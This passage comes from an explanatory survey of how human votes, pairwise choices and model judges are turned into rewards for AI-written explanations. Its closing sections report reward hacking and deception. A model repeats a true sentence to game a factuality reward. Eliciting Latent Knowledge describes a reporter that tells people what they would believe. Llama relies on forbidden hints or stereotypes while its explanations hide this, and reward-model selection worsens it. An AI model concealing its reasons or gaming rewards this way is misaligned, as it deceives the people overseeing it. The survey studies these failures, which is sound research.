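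On CommonsenseQA, the filter picked a unanimously accepted explanation for 59.9% of test items, compared with 30.6% for picking at random and 52.0% for picking the explanation that GPT-3 rated most probable. On the sentence pairs, the filter succeeded for 38.7% of items, random choice for 14.7% and GPT-3's most probable explanation for 32.0%. The filter did nearly as well when trained on one vote per explanation instead of three (57.4% and 38.5%), so fewer votes may be enough. In a new comparison with ECQA, workers preferred the filtered GPT-3 explanations 70.1% of the time and the human ones 19.9%, although agreement on individual items was close to chance, with an alpha of 0.05. In the comparison with e-SNLI, filtering made little difference.

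To see what influenced the workers' votes, the researchers correlated acceptance with the other ratings, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match in ranking. Grammar had the highest correlation (0.31), followed by whether a reader could judge the statement's truth without more context (0.25) and whether it supported the answer (0.22). Adding new information had a correlation of only 0.05. An explanation that restates the question with the answer filled in adds nothing, but it is true and grammatical, and people often accept it. A filter given only the explanation, without the question or answer, still succeeded on 47.3% of CommonsenseQA items, so acceptance depends partly on wording alone. Despite the weak correlation between acceptance and new information, when the full filter selected something other than GPT-3's first choice, its selection tended to contain more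 new information.

The votes are even less informative about GPT-3's own reasons. When GPT-3 answered the items itself, it got only 50.8% of the CommonsenseQA questions and 46% of the sentence pairs right. Workers had rated its explanations about equally well whether or not it would have chosen the answer it was explaining. GPT-3 could evidently justify an answer it wouldn't have given, and the researchers advised against using its explanations in practice until someone understood why. Training a model on such votes with preference optimisation can even make its explanations less faithful.

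### From choices to a reward

A vote is already a number, but a choice between two explanations isn't. To train a reward model on choices, developers usually use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose that every explanation has a positive strength, and that its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the combined strength:

P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

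Strengths must be positive, which is inconvenient for a network that can output any number. So let the network output a score, and define the strength as *e* raised to that score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the strength of A gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two explanations of the race-dog label have scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1, and the predicted probability that an annotator picks the first is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Training then adjusts the network to make people's choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log P for the explanation they chose. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator picks the first explanation and 1.31 if they pick the second. The push on the scores is also almost three times as strong for the second, because the network had given that choice a low probability. After enough comparisons, the network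 can score explanations that nobody has compared. Direct preference optimisation uses the same formula, but computes the scores from how much more probable each text has become since training began.

Researchers collect such choices in large numbers (18,891 for one project in 2026), but the scores fitted to them don't show whether an explanation is acceptable. Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would fit the same choices as 1.2 and 0.2. GPT-3's explanations beat CoS-E's by 78.9% to 7.2%. Leaving out ties, this corresponds to a score difference of about 2.4 if all explanations from the same source have the same score. Despite this very large difference, the workers unanimously accepted fewer than half of those GPT-3 explanations.

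The formula also treats disagreement and indecision alike. A score difference of 1, which corresponds to a 73% win rate, could come from a hundred people who all lean slightly towards the first explanation, or from 73 who firmly prefer it and 27 who firmly prefer the other. And because each explanation gets a single score, if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. People's choices may not follow this rule if they prefer A to B for its brevity and B to C for its detail.

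### When an explanation changes the judge's mind

All of this assumes that people already have a standard for judging an explanation, and that reading the explanation doesn't change it. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this assumption. The study used 100 everyday questions, half from CommonsenseQA and half from Social IQA, which covers social situations. Each question was paired with its correct answer and one wrong answer, and GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each of the 200 answers.

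One question is where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer is "bedroom". The argument for this answer is that bedrooms are private and quiet, and the argument against it is that people in many households share bedrooms. Neither argument contains new facts about the person in the question.

People then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading one argument or both. Five people rated each combination, for 3,000 ratings in all. The table gives the average change from ratings the same group had collected earlier without arguments.

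| Answer | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, Social IQA | −0.26 | −1.39 | −0.75 |
| Correct, CommonsenseQA | −0.44 | −1.08 | −0.65 |
| Wrong, Social IQA | +0.47 | −0.49 | +0.05 |
| Wrong, CommonsenseQA | +0.45 | −0.45 | −0.17 |

Arguments for wrong answers made them seem more plausible, and arguments against correct answers lowered the answers' ratings by more than a point. Even arguments for correct answers lowered the answers' ratings. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers infer that it is no more than plausible.

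Since the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, some of the change might be due to different raters. But that can't explain the gap between the two kinds of argument. Wrong answers on Social IQA averaged 2.81 on a five-point scale with an argument in favour and 1.85 with an argument against. These were also common-sense questions, which people shouldn't need a model's help to answer.

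An explanation can change the standard people use to judge it. Annotators deciding whether an argument supports an answer rely partly on how plausible the answer seems, and the argument has just changed that. A persuasive argument for a wrong answer can therefore get a higher rating because it makes the answer seem more plausible. Disagreeing with an answer can also make its explanation hard to judge fairly. Wiegreffe and colleagues ran into this problem in pilot tests, so they told workers to treat the given answer as correct. This keeps the standard fixed, but it requires knowing the correct answer and produces no feedback on explanations of wrong answers. Asking people to rate the answer before they see the explanation would at least show how much the explanation changed their opinion.

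### Language models as judges

Reinforcement learning can require scores for far more explanations than people could read, even at eight seconds each. Developers therefore increasingly ask a language model to judge them, often using a written list of criteria, called a rubric.

*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations of predictions by conventional machine-learning models, such as lists of the most important factors. Its average ratings correlated at 0.693 with those of 48 people. But this figure pools eight scales, such as clarity and faithfulness, and only four explanations. On single scales, the correlation ranged from 1 for simplicity to −0.89 for how well an explanation supports a decision, and four explanations are too few to draw firm conclusions from either.

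To test faithfulness on a larger set of explanations, Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues removed the factors that each explanation ranked highest and measured how much the prediction changed. The change should be large if the ranking is faithful. The judge's faithfulness ratings had almost no relation to this measure (−0.13). The ratings did track how stable an explanation was under small changes to the input, but a stable explanation can still be wrong.

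Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, compared three model judges with three senior law students. Both groups rated GPT-5.4's legal reasoning about free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On how thorough each step of the reasoning was, the model judges agreed with one another (alpha 0.41) much more than the students did (0.09), yet each judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges share a pattern of their own rather than a human standard. Perhaps, but an average of three people who agree so little is a noisy target for any judge. (The students were usually within a point of one another. Their alpha was low mainly because nearly all their ratings were high.)

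Students and model judges did rank three ways of prompting GPT-5.4 in the same order. Model judges may therefore be able to tell which system explains better on average, but be poor at choosing the better of two explanations. Training depends on comparing individual explanations, since methods like GRPO compare several outputs for the same input. Two other small studies also give little evidence that judges agree with people. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) reports no significant correlation between any of three judges and a user study. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found at best fair agreement between judges and one legal expert, on 30 documents, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

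The verdict on an explanation depends largely on what the judge has to decide, such as whether it is true or whether acting on it would work. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studies explanations of why a set of rules denied a request. In one case, a family is refused public housing both because its assets exceed the limit and because it owns a suitable home. A model's explanation mentions only the assets. This is true, but if the family reduces its assets and reapplies, it will be refused again. Because the rules are explicit, a program can compute exactly whether changing the facts an explanation cites could reverse the decision.

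When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, three model judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. Given one explanation that could help and one that couldn't, they would rate the helpful one higher only 56% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge scored 97%, the second 92% and the third 67%. Arunkumar V notes that only the exact computation revealed which judges were good enough to trust. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), a small study of explanations for software failures, fits this pattern. Model judges matched people well on whether an explanation identified the cause and a remedy, but less well on whether it was brief enough, which people also disagreed about.

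Rubrics make the question more specific, but their quality matters. *RubricBench* (2026), which covers model responses in general, reports that a judge picked the better of two responses 83% of the time with human-written rubrics and 54% with model-written ones. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) used GPT-4o to check explanations of jokes against a list of points that each explanation had to cover. GPT-4o agreed with experts on 92% of 300 judgments. However, it gave credit for about 15% of the points that the experts said were missing, and a model in training could learn to exploit this leniency.

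Model judges also share some human weaknesses. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), people and models both gave higher ratings to longer explanations (correlations of 0.46 and 0.51). Both also preferred text that was harder to read, and the models' preference was stronger. The longer explanations may have been better, but a model trained on such ratings would probably learn to write long, dense ones. When Palta and colleagues repeated their experiment on 17 language models, arguments for wrong answers raised the models' ratings by 0.8 to 1.0 points, about twice as much as they raised people's.

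Netflix keeps people involved throughout the process described in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026), in which language models judge short texts explaining why a viewer might like a title. People labelled about 900 of these texts as pass or fail and wrote a reason for each fail. A language model then repeatedly revised the judges' rubrics, using cases where a judge gave the wrong verdict or rejected a text for the wrong reason. The judges' reasons matter because the system sends them back to the model that wrote the text, which gets up to three more attempts. More than 75% of the texts eventually passed, and Netflix discarded the rest. So far the judges' critiques have only guided revisions, but Kong and colleagues propose using the judges as reward models to train the model that writes the texts.

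Each week, at least three people also rate a new sample of about 300 texts, and their majority verdict becomes the reference. A judge passes if it scores no more than two standard deviations below the average human rater. Every judge passed during a five-week test. The rule avoids penalizing judges for cases that people also find hard, but it makes the check weakest where people disagree most.

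## Quality when several different explanations are right

People who disagree about an explanation may all be right. In one pair of sentences, the premise says that someone stepped across a threshold just as "Tommy brought the picture down with terrific force on his head", and the hypothesis is "Tommy hurt his head bringing the picture down." Three of four annotators labelled the pair as entailment, one of them because "the picture hit Tommy in the head". Another of the three also labelled it neutral, because it is "ambiguous if Tommy hurt himself or another guy". Both labels are reasonable, since "his head" could mean Tommy's or the other person's. The fourth annotator chose contradiction and wrote, "Tommy is not hurt but rather bad strong emotion".

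In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate mistakes from legitimate disagreement. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs that earlier annotators had disagreed about, choosing one or more labels for each pair and explaining each label in one sentence. At least a month later, the same four read all 1,933 explanations, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had chosen it later rejected their own explanation for it. By this definition, the contradiction label for Tommy was an error and the other two labels were not.

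Of the 878 labels, 129 were errors. After the annotators withdrew the explanations they no longer accepted, their agreement on labels rose from an alpha of 0.35 to 0.50, but the pairs still had an average of 1.5 labels each.

The number of errors depends on who judges the explanations. Another premise gives the price of a newspaper preprint as possibly "as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction because "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5", then rejected this explanation in the second round. Two of the other three annotators accepted it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count the label as an error, but a vote among the other annotators would have kept it. Across the dataset, such votes remove more labels than their rule does, leaving an average of 1.28 per pair. Some annotators may also have changed their minds in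 the second round because they read one another's explanations before judging their own.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the explanations, and used the ratings to rank the labels from most to least suspicious. Of the top 100 labels, 46 were errors. About 15 would be expected by chance, and ranking by the other annotators' votes found 47. But at least 43 of the other 54 labels in GPT-4's top 100 were valid labels for pairs that had more than one. A developer who used these ratings to clean a dataset would delete many of the legitimate alternatives.

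### Scoring against a single reference

Comparing a model's explanation with one human reference has the same problem. ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. Its usual form is

score = 2 × length of shared sequence / (words in explanation + words in reference)

Suppose the reference is the seven-word explanation "the picture hit Tommy in the head". The table shows scores for two of the annotators' other explanations and for an invented, incorrect one.

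| Explanation | Shared words in order | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Tommy hurt his head with the picture" | 2 | 0.29 |
| "ambiguous if Tommy hurt himself or another guy" | 1 | 0.13 |
| "the picture did not hit Tommy in the head" (invented) | 7 | 0.88 |

The invented explanation denies what the reference asserts, yet it gets by far the highest score.

Embedding scores are less literal. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the score measures how similar the two lists are. This should raise the score of the first explanation in the table, which makes nearly the same point as the reference. It helps the second much less, because the ambiguity of "his" is a different point. Chen, Hong and colleagues add in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) that both kinds of score reward content from the input,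 which all explanations of the same item tend to share.

Collecting more reference explanations helps only if somebody has already written the alternative that the model comes up with. Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023) object in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* that existing measures of whether an explanation is complete need a reference and can't score reasoning that differs from it.

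### Whether the differences are noise

Averaging annotators' explanations would be harmless if they differed only at random. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats human labels as measurements with several sources of error. It uses the VariErr data because the two rounds make it possible to separate an item's difficulty from consistent differences between annotators. Chen and colleagues looked for such differences in the explanations.

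The researchers computed an embedding of each label and explanation together, then subtracted the part that pointed in the same direction as the embedding of the sentence pair. This removed some of the information about the topic, so more of what remained reflected the annotator. They then trained a classifier on half the items to identify which of the four annotators had written each response, and tested it on the other half. It was right 57.3% of the time from a single response, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96.4% of the time when they averaged 50 responses by the same person. Averaging helps because topics vary from item to item and largely cancel out, while a person's habits recur. For example, one annotator wrote the longest explanations, and another used the first person most.

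The classifier shows that the annotators have stable ways of labelling and explaining, so their differences are not just noise. But a consistent annotator isn't necessarily a good one. Whoever pasted "rivers flow trough valleys" into CoS-E 529 times, for example, would be extremely easy to identify. Showing which explanations make sense requires something like VariErr's second round.

### Learning one person's way of explaining

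Chen and colleagues used these differences to train models that imitate particular annotators. They first used supervised fine-tuning to train a separate set of added parameters on each annotator's labels and explanations, with 251 to 282 examples per person in VariErr. Their method, cross-annotator preference optimisation (CAPO), then applies direct preference optimisation, with the target annotator's response as the chosen one and another annotator's response to the same item as the rejected one. In VariErr the two responses must have the same label, so that the model has to learn from the explanations and not just from each annotator's label preferences.

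The loss is −log P, the same as for a reward model trained on people's choices, but a response's score is now β (set to 0.1) times the rise in its log-probability since fine-tuning. At the start, both scores are zero, so the loss is 0.69. If the target's response doubles in probability and the other's halves, the scores differ by 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63.

The rejected response here is also a valid explanation, but it is less typical of the target annotator. When the model is learning to imitate whoever wrote the rejected response instead, that response becomes the preferred one and the other is rejected.

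The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on VariErr and on R2, a dataset in which annotators rate how similar two questions are in meaning. The prompting method gave the model 50 of the annotator's past responses and a written profile. "Classifier confidence" is the average probability that a classifier assigned to the intended annotator, based on groups of 20 outputs. For the last column, a language model compared a single output with the four human responses to the same item and picked the most similar, so guessing would score 25%.

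| Dataset | Method | Same label or rating as annotator | ROUGE-L | Classifier confidence | Judge picked the right annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VariErr | Prompting | 54.5% | 0.201 | 0.494 | 28.2% |
| VariErr | Fine-tuning | 63.8% | 0.283 | 0.845 | 30.0% |
| VariErr | CAPO | 62.7% | 0.281 | 0.867 | 32.8% |
| R2 | Prompting | 41.5% | 0.276 | 0.947 | 51.0% |
| R2 | Fine-tuning | 45.0% | 0.307 | 0.929 | 51.2% |
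| R2 | CAPO | 45.5% | 0.316 | 0.964 | 56.0% |

On VariErr, fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement over prompting, and CAPO adds a little. The classifier's confidence slightly overstates CAPO's performance, because the researchers used a similar classifier to decide which version of each CAPO model to keep. CAPO also scored higher with the judge, which they didn't use for this selection. Even CAPO's score of 32.8% is not far above guessing, so it is still hard to tell from a single explanation whom the model is imitating.

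Two people who rated 50 VariErr samples both ranked CAPO first, fine-tuning second and prompting last. In one sample, the premise is "He's a bad lot" and the hypothesis is that he is dishonest. The target annotator had written that bad people can be honest or dishonest. The CAPO model made the same point, but the fine-tuned model missed it, writing that he could also be a good person.

CAPO avoids averaging across people, but somebody has to choose which person to imitate. Imitating a person also means imitating their bad habits, which Chen and colleagues warn preference training may exaggerate. The method also needs hundreds of explanations from each person, which a developer won't have for most readers.

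### Splitting quality into parts

A general-purpose reward model also applies somebody's standard, though perhaps not one chosen for judging explanations. Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026) argue that reward models tuned for broad safety penalise good explanations of why a post is hateful, because these often have to mention the stereotype behind the post. Separate scores would show whether an explanation lost points for being wrong or for repeating something offensive.

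Ramnath and colleagues built a system of this kind, called MaRio, for a small model that writes an explanation and then answers a question. They first trained the model on GPT-3 explanations that had led to correct answers, then trained it further using four scores.

| Score | How MaRio computes it | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Another model's estimate of whether the explanation makes sense | 0 to 1 |
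| Consistency | P(correct answer, given question and explanation) − P(correct answer, given question alone) | −1 to 1 |
| Diversity | Share of two-word sequences that are distinct × the same for three words × the same for four words | 0 to 1 |
| Task correctness | Whether the model's answer is right | 0 or 1 |

Plausibility here means that an explanation makes sense on its own, which is narrower than being convincing to people. Consistency measures how much an explanation helps another model reach the correct answer. If that model assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.4 from the question alone and 0.7 with the explanation, the score is 0.3. Neither score measures faithfulness, because neither depends on how the explaining model reached its answer.

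None of the four scores uses a reference explanation, so two different reasons for the same answer can both score well. However, the consistency and task correctness scores allow only one correct answer. If the answer key lists entailment for the Tommy pair, the explanation about ambiguity will probably lose points for consistency, and the neutral answer that follows it will score zero for correctness.

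MaRio keeps the scores separate during training instead of adding them together. For each score, it sorts the model's outputs into bins from worst to best (five bins, or two for task correctness) and attaches a marker for the bin. The model trains on outputs with all four markers attached, and so learns what a high or low score on each property looks like. For a new question, the prompt contains the markers for the best bins. In one version the model learns all four kinds of marker together, and in another the researchers introduce them one at a time.

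This avoids setting weights but still requires choosing an order for the markers, and four scores allow 24 orders. If no possible explanation is best on every score, the model still has to compromise, in a way that nobody specified. Ramnath and colleagues needed a single number to compare systems, so they rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1 and took an unweighted average.

The weights given to plausibility and consistency can determine which explanation ranks higher. Take two invented explanations of the race-dog label. Explanation A, "Race tracks are usually bigger than yards", is true but supports the label weakly. Explanation B, "Nobody has a race track in their yard", supports it strongly but overstates the case. Suppose A scores 0.9 for plausibility and 0.2 for consistency, while B scores 0.5 and 0.7.

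| How the two scores are combined | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Plausibility 0.6, consistency 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Equal weights, after rescaling consistency to run from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

B wins with equal weights, but A wins if the weights shift slightly towards plausibility. The last row applies the rescaling that Ramnath and colleagues used for their average. Consistency can range from −1 to 1, so rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 halves the gap between the two explanations' consistency scores, and A wins even with equal weights. The effect of equal weights therefore depends on the scales of the scores. The choice of weights can change the winner unless one explanation is at least as good as the other on every score.

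MaRio improved on supervised fine-tuning alone. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, accuracy rose from 57.6% to 65.1%, plausibility from 0.33 to 0.39 and consistency from −0.02 to 0.04. Three people who knew the correct answer also compared the explanations for each question. Across five datasets, the majority preferred only MaRio's explanation for 67% to 83% of questions.

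People also noticed differences that the average score did not show. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, Ramnath and colleagues compared MaRio with a model they had repeatedly trained on those of its own explanations that led to correct answers. The average scores were almost identical, at 68.6 and 68.5, yet people preferred MaRio's explanations for 69.7% of questions and the other model's for 22.9%. Either the weights used in the average were wrong or the four scores left out something that readers care about.

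Leaving a quality out of the reward can also do damage during training. In a separate experiment on StrategyQA, Ramnath and colleagues rewarded explanations that a larger model rated as factually correct. Asked whether a snow leopard can swim, their model wrote, "The snow leopard is a cat. The snow leopard is a cat." Repeating a true statement is an easy way to stay factual. To discourage this, the researchers added a second reward for diversity, on which that explanation would score only 6/11 × 6/10 × 6/9, or about 0.22. The model then began to leave its explanations unfinished. Asked whether someone on Venus would be unlikely to get hypothermia, it defined hypothermia and stopped. A score for completeness might have caught this, but the researchers didn't have a reliable one.

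### Predicting a range of judgments

An average rating hides disagreement, as does a score fitted to people's choices. An explanation that everyone rates 0.6 has the same average as one that half rate 0.9 and half rate 0.3. A reward model that predicted the whole distribution of judgments could distinguish the two.

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, trained a reward model that generates distributions, and they claim it captures the "pluralistic and probabilistic nature of human judgments". Their explaining model receives a situation or question but not the decision made, and its explanation should let a reader infer that decision. Three small language models stand in for human readers. Each reads the question and explanation and assigns a probability to every possible answer.

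The reward model is a rectified flow, a kind of network that turns random numbers into realistic data. Here it starts with one random number per answer and moves them step by step until they resemble a reader's list of probabilities. To train it, the researchers take a random start z₀ and a real list z₁, pick a point between them, and have the network predict the direction of travel:

point at time *t* = *t* × z₁ + (1 − *t*) × z₀

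direction to predict = z₁ − z₀

If the random start for one answer is −0.4 and a reader gave that answer 0.8, then the value a quarter of the way from the start to the reader's score is −0.1, and the network should predict 1.2, the difference between them. After training, different random starts lead to different lists, and the spread of those lists is the predicted range of judgments about one explanation.

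Much of the real disagreement never enters the training data, because Yang and colleagues keep a reader's probabilities only if the reader gave the highest one to the actual decision. A reader who draws a different conclusion from the explanation therefore has no direct influence on the flow. They then discard most of the remaining information by rewarding an explanation with the actual decision's average score across the generated lists. The two explanations that both average 0.6 would still earn the same reward.

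The readers are also all language models, and Yang and colleagues never compare the predicted distributions with a measured distribution of human judgments. They rely on a theorem instead. It assumes that the readers' scores are human scores plus random noise of size σᵣ that averages out to zero. The flow's random starts have size σ, and the theorem sets a limit on how far its output can be from the human distribution:

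distance ≤ ε + L × √n × |σ − σᵣ|

Here *n* is the number of possible answers, ε is the error in fitting the language models' scores, and *L* limits how much the flow can stretch distances. If σ matches σᵣ, the last term disappears, leaving only the fitting error. The flow would then have removed the noise and recovered what people think.

The proof doesn't establish this. It bounds the total distance by adding the distance from the flow's output to the language models' scores and the distance from those scores to human judgments, but it treats the last distance as zero. The lemma after the theorem gives that distance as √n × σᵣ, which is 2 for four answers and noise of size 1. The bound should include this term, and it is then no better than the one Yang and colleagues give for a model without a flow, assuming that both fit equally well. Even a sound proof would depend on the models' errors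 being random, whereas Raina and colleagues found that model judges share a pattern of their own.

The rewards seem to produce more useful explanations. GPT-4o inferred the right answer from 77.2% of explanations on a set of professional exam questions, compared with 70.3% when the three language models supplied the rewards directly. On mathematics problems, the figures were 80.4% and 69.4%. Forty-five people each read explanations for three mathematics problems and inferred the right answer 89.2% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the next best method. But these problems have one right answer, so the results provide little evidence about variety in human judgment.

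The gain may come from overruling mistaken readers. In one exam question, a customer slips on an egg roll in a restaurant, and the main point of the explanation is that the egg roll had been on the floor for a long time. A language model that read this explanation gave 93% to an answer about unsafe premises. The flow gave its highest score to the correct answer, which depends on how long the egg roll had been there. Correcting such mistakes is useful for an exam, but a reward model meant to preserve different opinions shouldn't shift dissenting judgments towards the answer key.

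Testing the claim properly would require many people to rate the same explanations, so that researchers could compare the predicted spread of ratings with the actual one. VariErr's four judgments per explanation would be a small start. Someone would still have to decide whose ratings to include and how to turn a distribution into a reward. Suppose ten people all rate one explanation 0.6, while seven of them rate another 0.9 and three rate it 0. The second has a higher average, 0.63 against 0.6, but a developer who needs an explanation that works for everyone should train towards the first.

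## How rewarding approval can make explanations less truthful

Readers judge an explanation only by its text, so they can all approve one that gives a false account of the model's reasons. A reward model has the same limitation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, points out that a reward reduces many qualities to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score.

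A true account can score lower than a false one when it reveals something the judge dislikes, such as that the model guessed or failed to follow an instruction. Training then pushes the model towards the false account. If the two always scored the same, training would favour neither.

### Reporting what happened or what people would believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) give a general version of this argument in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A prediction model forecasts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and the system picks a plan whose forecast looks good to people. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so the video would look fine even though the diamond was gone. To forecast that video correctly, the prediction model must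 account for the tampering somewhere in its computations. Christiano and colleagues want to train a reporter, an added part of the network that uses those computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

People supply the training answers, using videos simple enough for them to tell what happened. At least two kinds of reporter could fit these answers. A direct translator converts the prediction model's internal information into human terms. For example, if the prediction model tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator answers with what it works out a person would conclude from the video and the plan.

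Suppose people label 1,000 videos and miss five thefts in which the thief left a convincing fake. (The numbers are invented.)

| Videos | Is the diamond there? | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 with nothing stolen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 195 with an obvious theft | No | No | No | No |
| 5 with a convincing fake | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| After training, with a hacked camera | No | No label | No | Yes |

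The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches 995, so training favours the human simulator. If every label were correct, both reporters would match all 1,000, and training would still not favour the direct translator, which is the honest one. Their answers would differ only after training, on videos that fool people.

The main reply is that training may find the direct translator anyway. The prediction model already represents the diamond's location, and translating that may be simpler than learning how people draw conclusions from videos. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, but they want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method that could fail in even one coherent scenario. Their argument shows that people's labels don't guarantee an honest reporter, but not how often training would produce a dishonest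 one. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

The report deals with facts about the outside world, which people can check at least in simple cases, but a model's reasons are harder to check. For the model that outputs "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "yard", the equivalent of the direct translator would report the word "yard", and the equivalent of the human simulator would write the sentence about race tracks. Annotators who don't know about the shortcut will prefer the sentence about race tracks every time, rather than in only five cases out of a thousand. The reply is also weaker here, because a pretrained language model has already learned from human text what sort of reasons people give, and those may be easier for it to produce than a description of its own computations.

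Experimenters can get round the lack of labels by planting a reason in the prompt themselves and checking whether it changes the answer.

### Forbidden hints in maths and pronoun questions

In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) did this with two tasks. Each task gives a model a useful hint and tells it not to use the hint.

In the first, called Math Book, the model answers a multiple-choice algebra problem. The prompt includes a "math book" that lists three problems, including the one to be solved, and gives worked solutions to that problem and one other. The prompt also says, "Do not use the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." In a control version, an unrelated solution replaces the relevant one.

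One problem asks how long Roy needs to take five tablets if he takes one every 15 minutes. Without the solution in its prompt, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, multiplied 5 by 15 and answered 75 minutes. With the solution, it gave the correct answer, 60 minutes. It explained this by counting from the first tablet at 0 minutes to the fifth at 60, as the solution does, and presented the reasoning as its own.

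In the second task, BiasQA, the model fills a gap in a sentence with a male or female pronoun. The hint is a profession that people associate with one gender, and the prompt tells the model not to rely on such stereotypes. The control version replaces the profession with a neutral word such as "person". In one example, a file clerk thanks a customer for allowing "him" or "her" to help with reorganisation. Llama chose "her" and called this "the most neutral option", but it chose "him" in the control version, where "person" replaced "file clerk".

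Ferreira and colleagues measure reliance on the hint by comparing results with and without it:

reliance = accuracy with the solution − accuracy without it

For BiasQA, the researchers use the share of stereotypical answers in place of accuracy. They also count how often the explanations mention using the hint. If reliance on the hint grows and these mentions don't become more frequent, the explanations are becoming less trustworthy. A larger Llama model is used to identify the mentions. Its labels matched the researchers' own on 95% of a sample of Math Book responses but only 79% for BiasQA, where it tended to find mentions that weren't there.

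The scores come from two publicly available reward models, with 27 billion and 8 billion parameters, whose training data included preferences about both reasoning and safety. To see what the larger model rewards, Ferreira and colleagues prepared three responses to each of 200 maths problems: a wrong answer, a correct answer that admitted using the solutions, and a correct answer without that admission. Both kinds of correct answer scored higher than wrong ones, but those with the admission scored lower than those without it. When the researchers removed the instruction not to use the solutions, the admission no longer lowered the score.

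Penalising a response that admits breaking an instruction is reasonable, but the reward model cannot detect whether a response without an admission also broke it.

### What the reward models select

Ferreira and colleagues first used the reward models without any training. Llama wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the one with the highest score. The table compares the larger reward model's picks with single responses from Llama.

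| Task | Measure | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math Book | Accuracy with the solution | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Math Book | Accuracy without the solution | 56.4% | 78.6% |
| Math Book | Admissions with the solution | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| BiasQA | Stereotypical answers with the profession | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| BiasQA | Stereotypical answers without the profession | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| BiasQA | Admissions with the profession | 23.3% | 30.3% |

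Most of the rise in maths accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6% probably didn't come from cheating. Picking the best of 16 responses also raised accuracy by 22 points when there was no solution to copy, and the amount the solution added to accuracy fell slightly, from 18.8 points to 15.0. The number of responses in which the model admitted using the solution also fell only slightly, from about seven to about four on a test of 254 problems. It is more telling that the solution still added 15 points to accuracy while almost no explanation mentioned it.

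BiasQA provides clearer evidence that the reward model makes explanations less truthful. Reliance on the profession rose from 7.6 points to 20.9, but admissions rose by only 7 points. In a smaller Llama model with 3 billion parameters, reliance on the maths solutions also rose after selection, from 11.8 points to 17.5, while admissions fell from 3.0% to 2.2%.

The researchers then trained Llama with direct preference optimisation. For each training prompt, the model wrote ten responses, and the highest-scoring one became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. They tested the effect of this training on both tasks, with both reward models and two ways of producing answers, for a total of eight comparisons. Reliance on the hint grew in seven of them, while the corresponding difference in admissions grew more slowly or shrank.

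They also counted individual unfaithful explanations, defined as cases where the model gives the correct or stereotypical answer with the hint and a different answer without it, but the explanation doesn't state that the model used the hint. Training with the larger reward model raised the share of unfaithful BiasQA explanations from 13.7% to 20.8% when Llama always wrote its most probable next word, while training with the smaller reward model left the share almost unchanged, at 13.2%.

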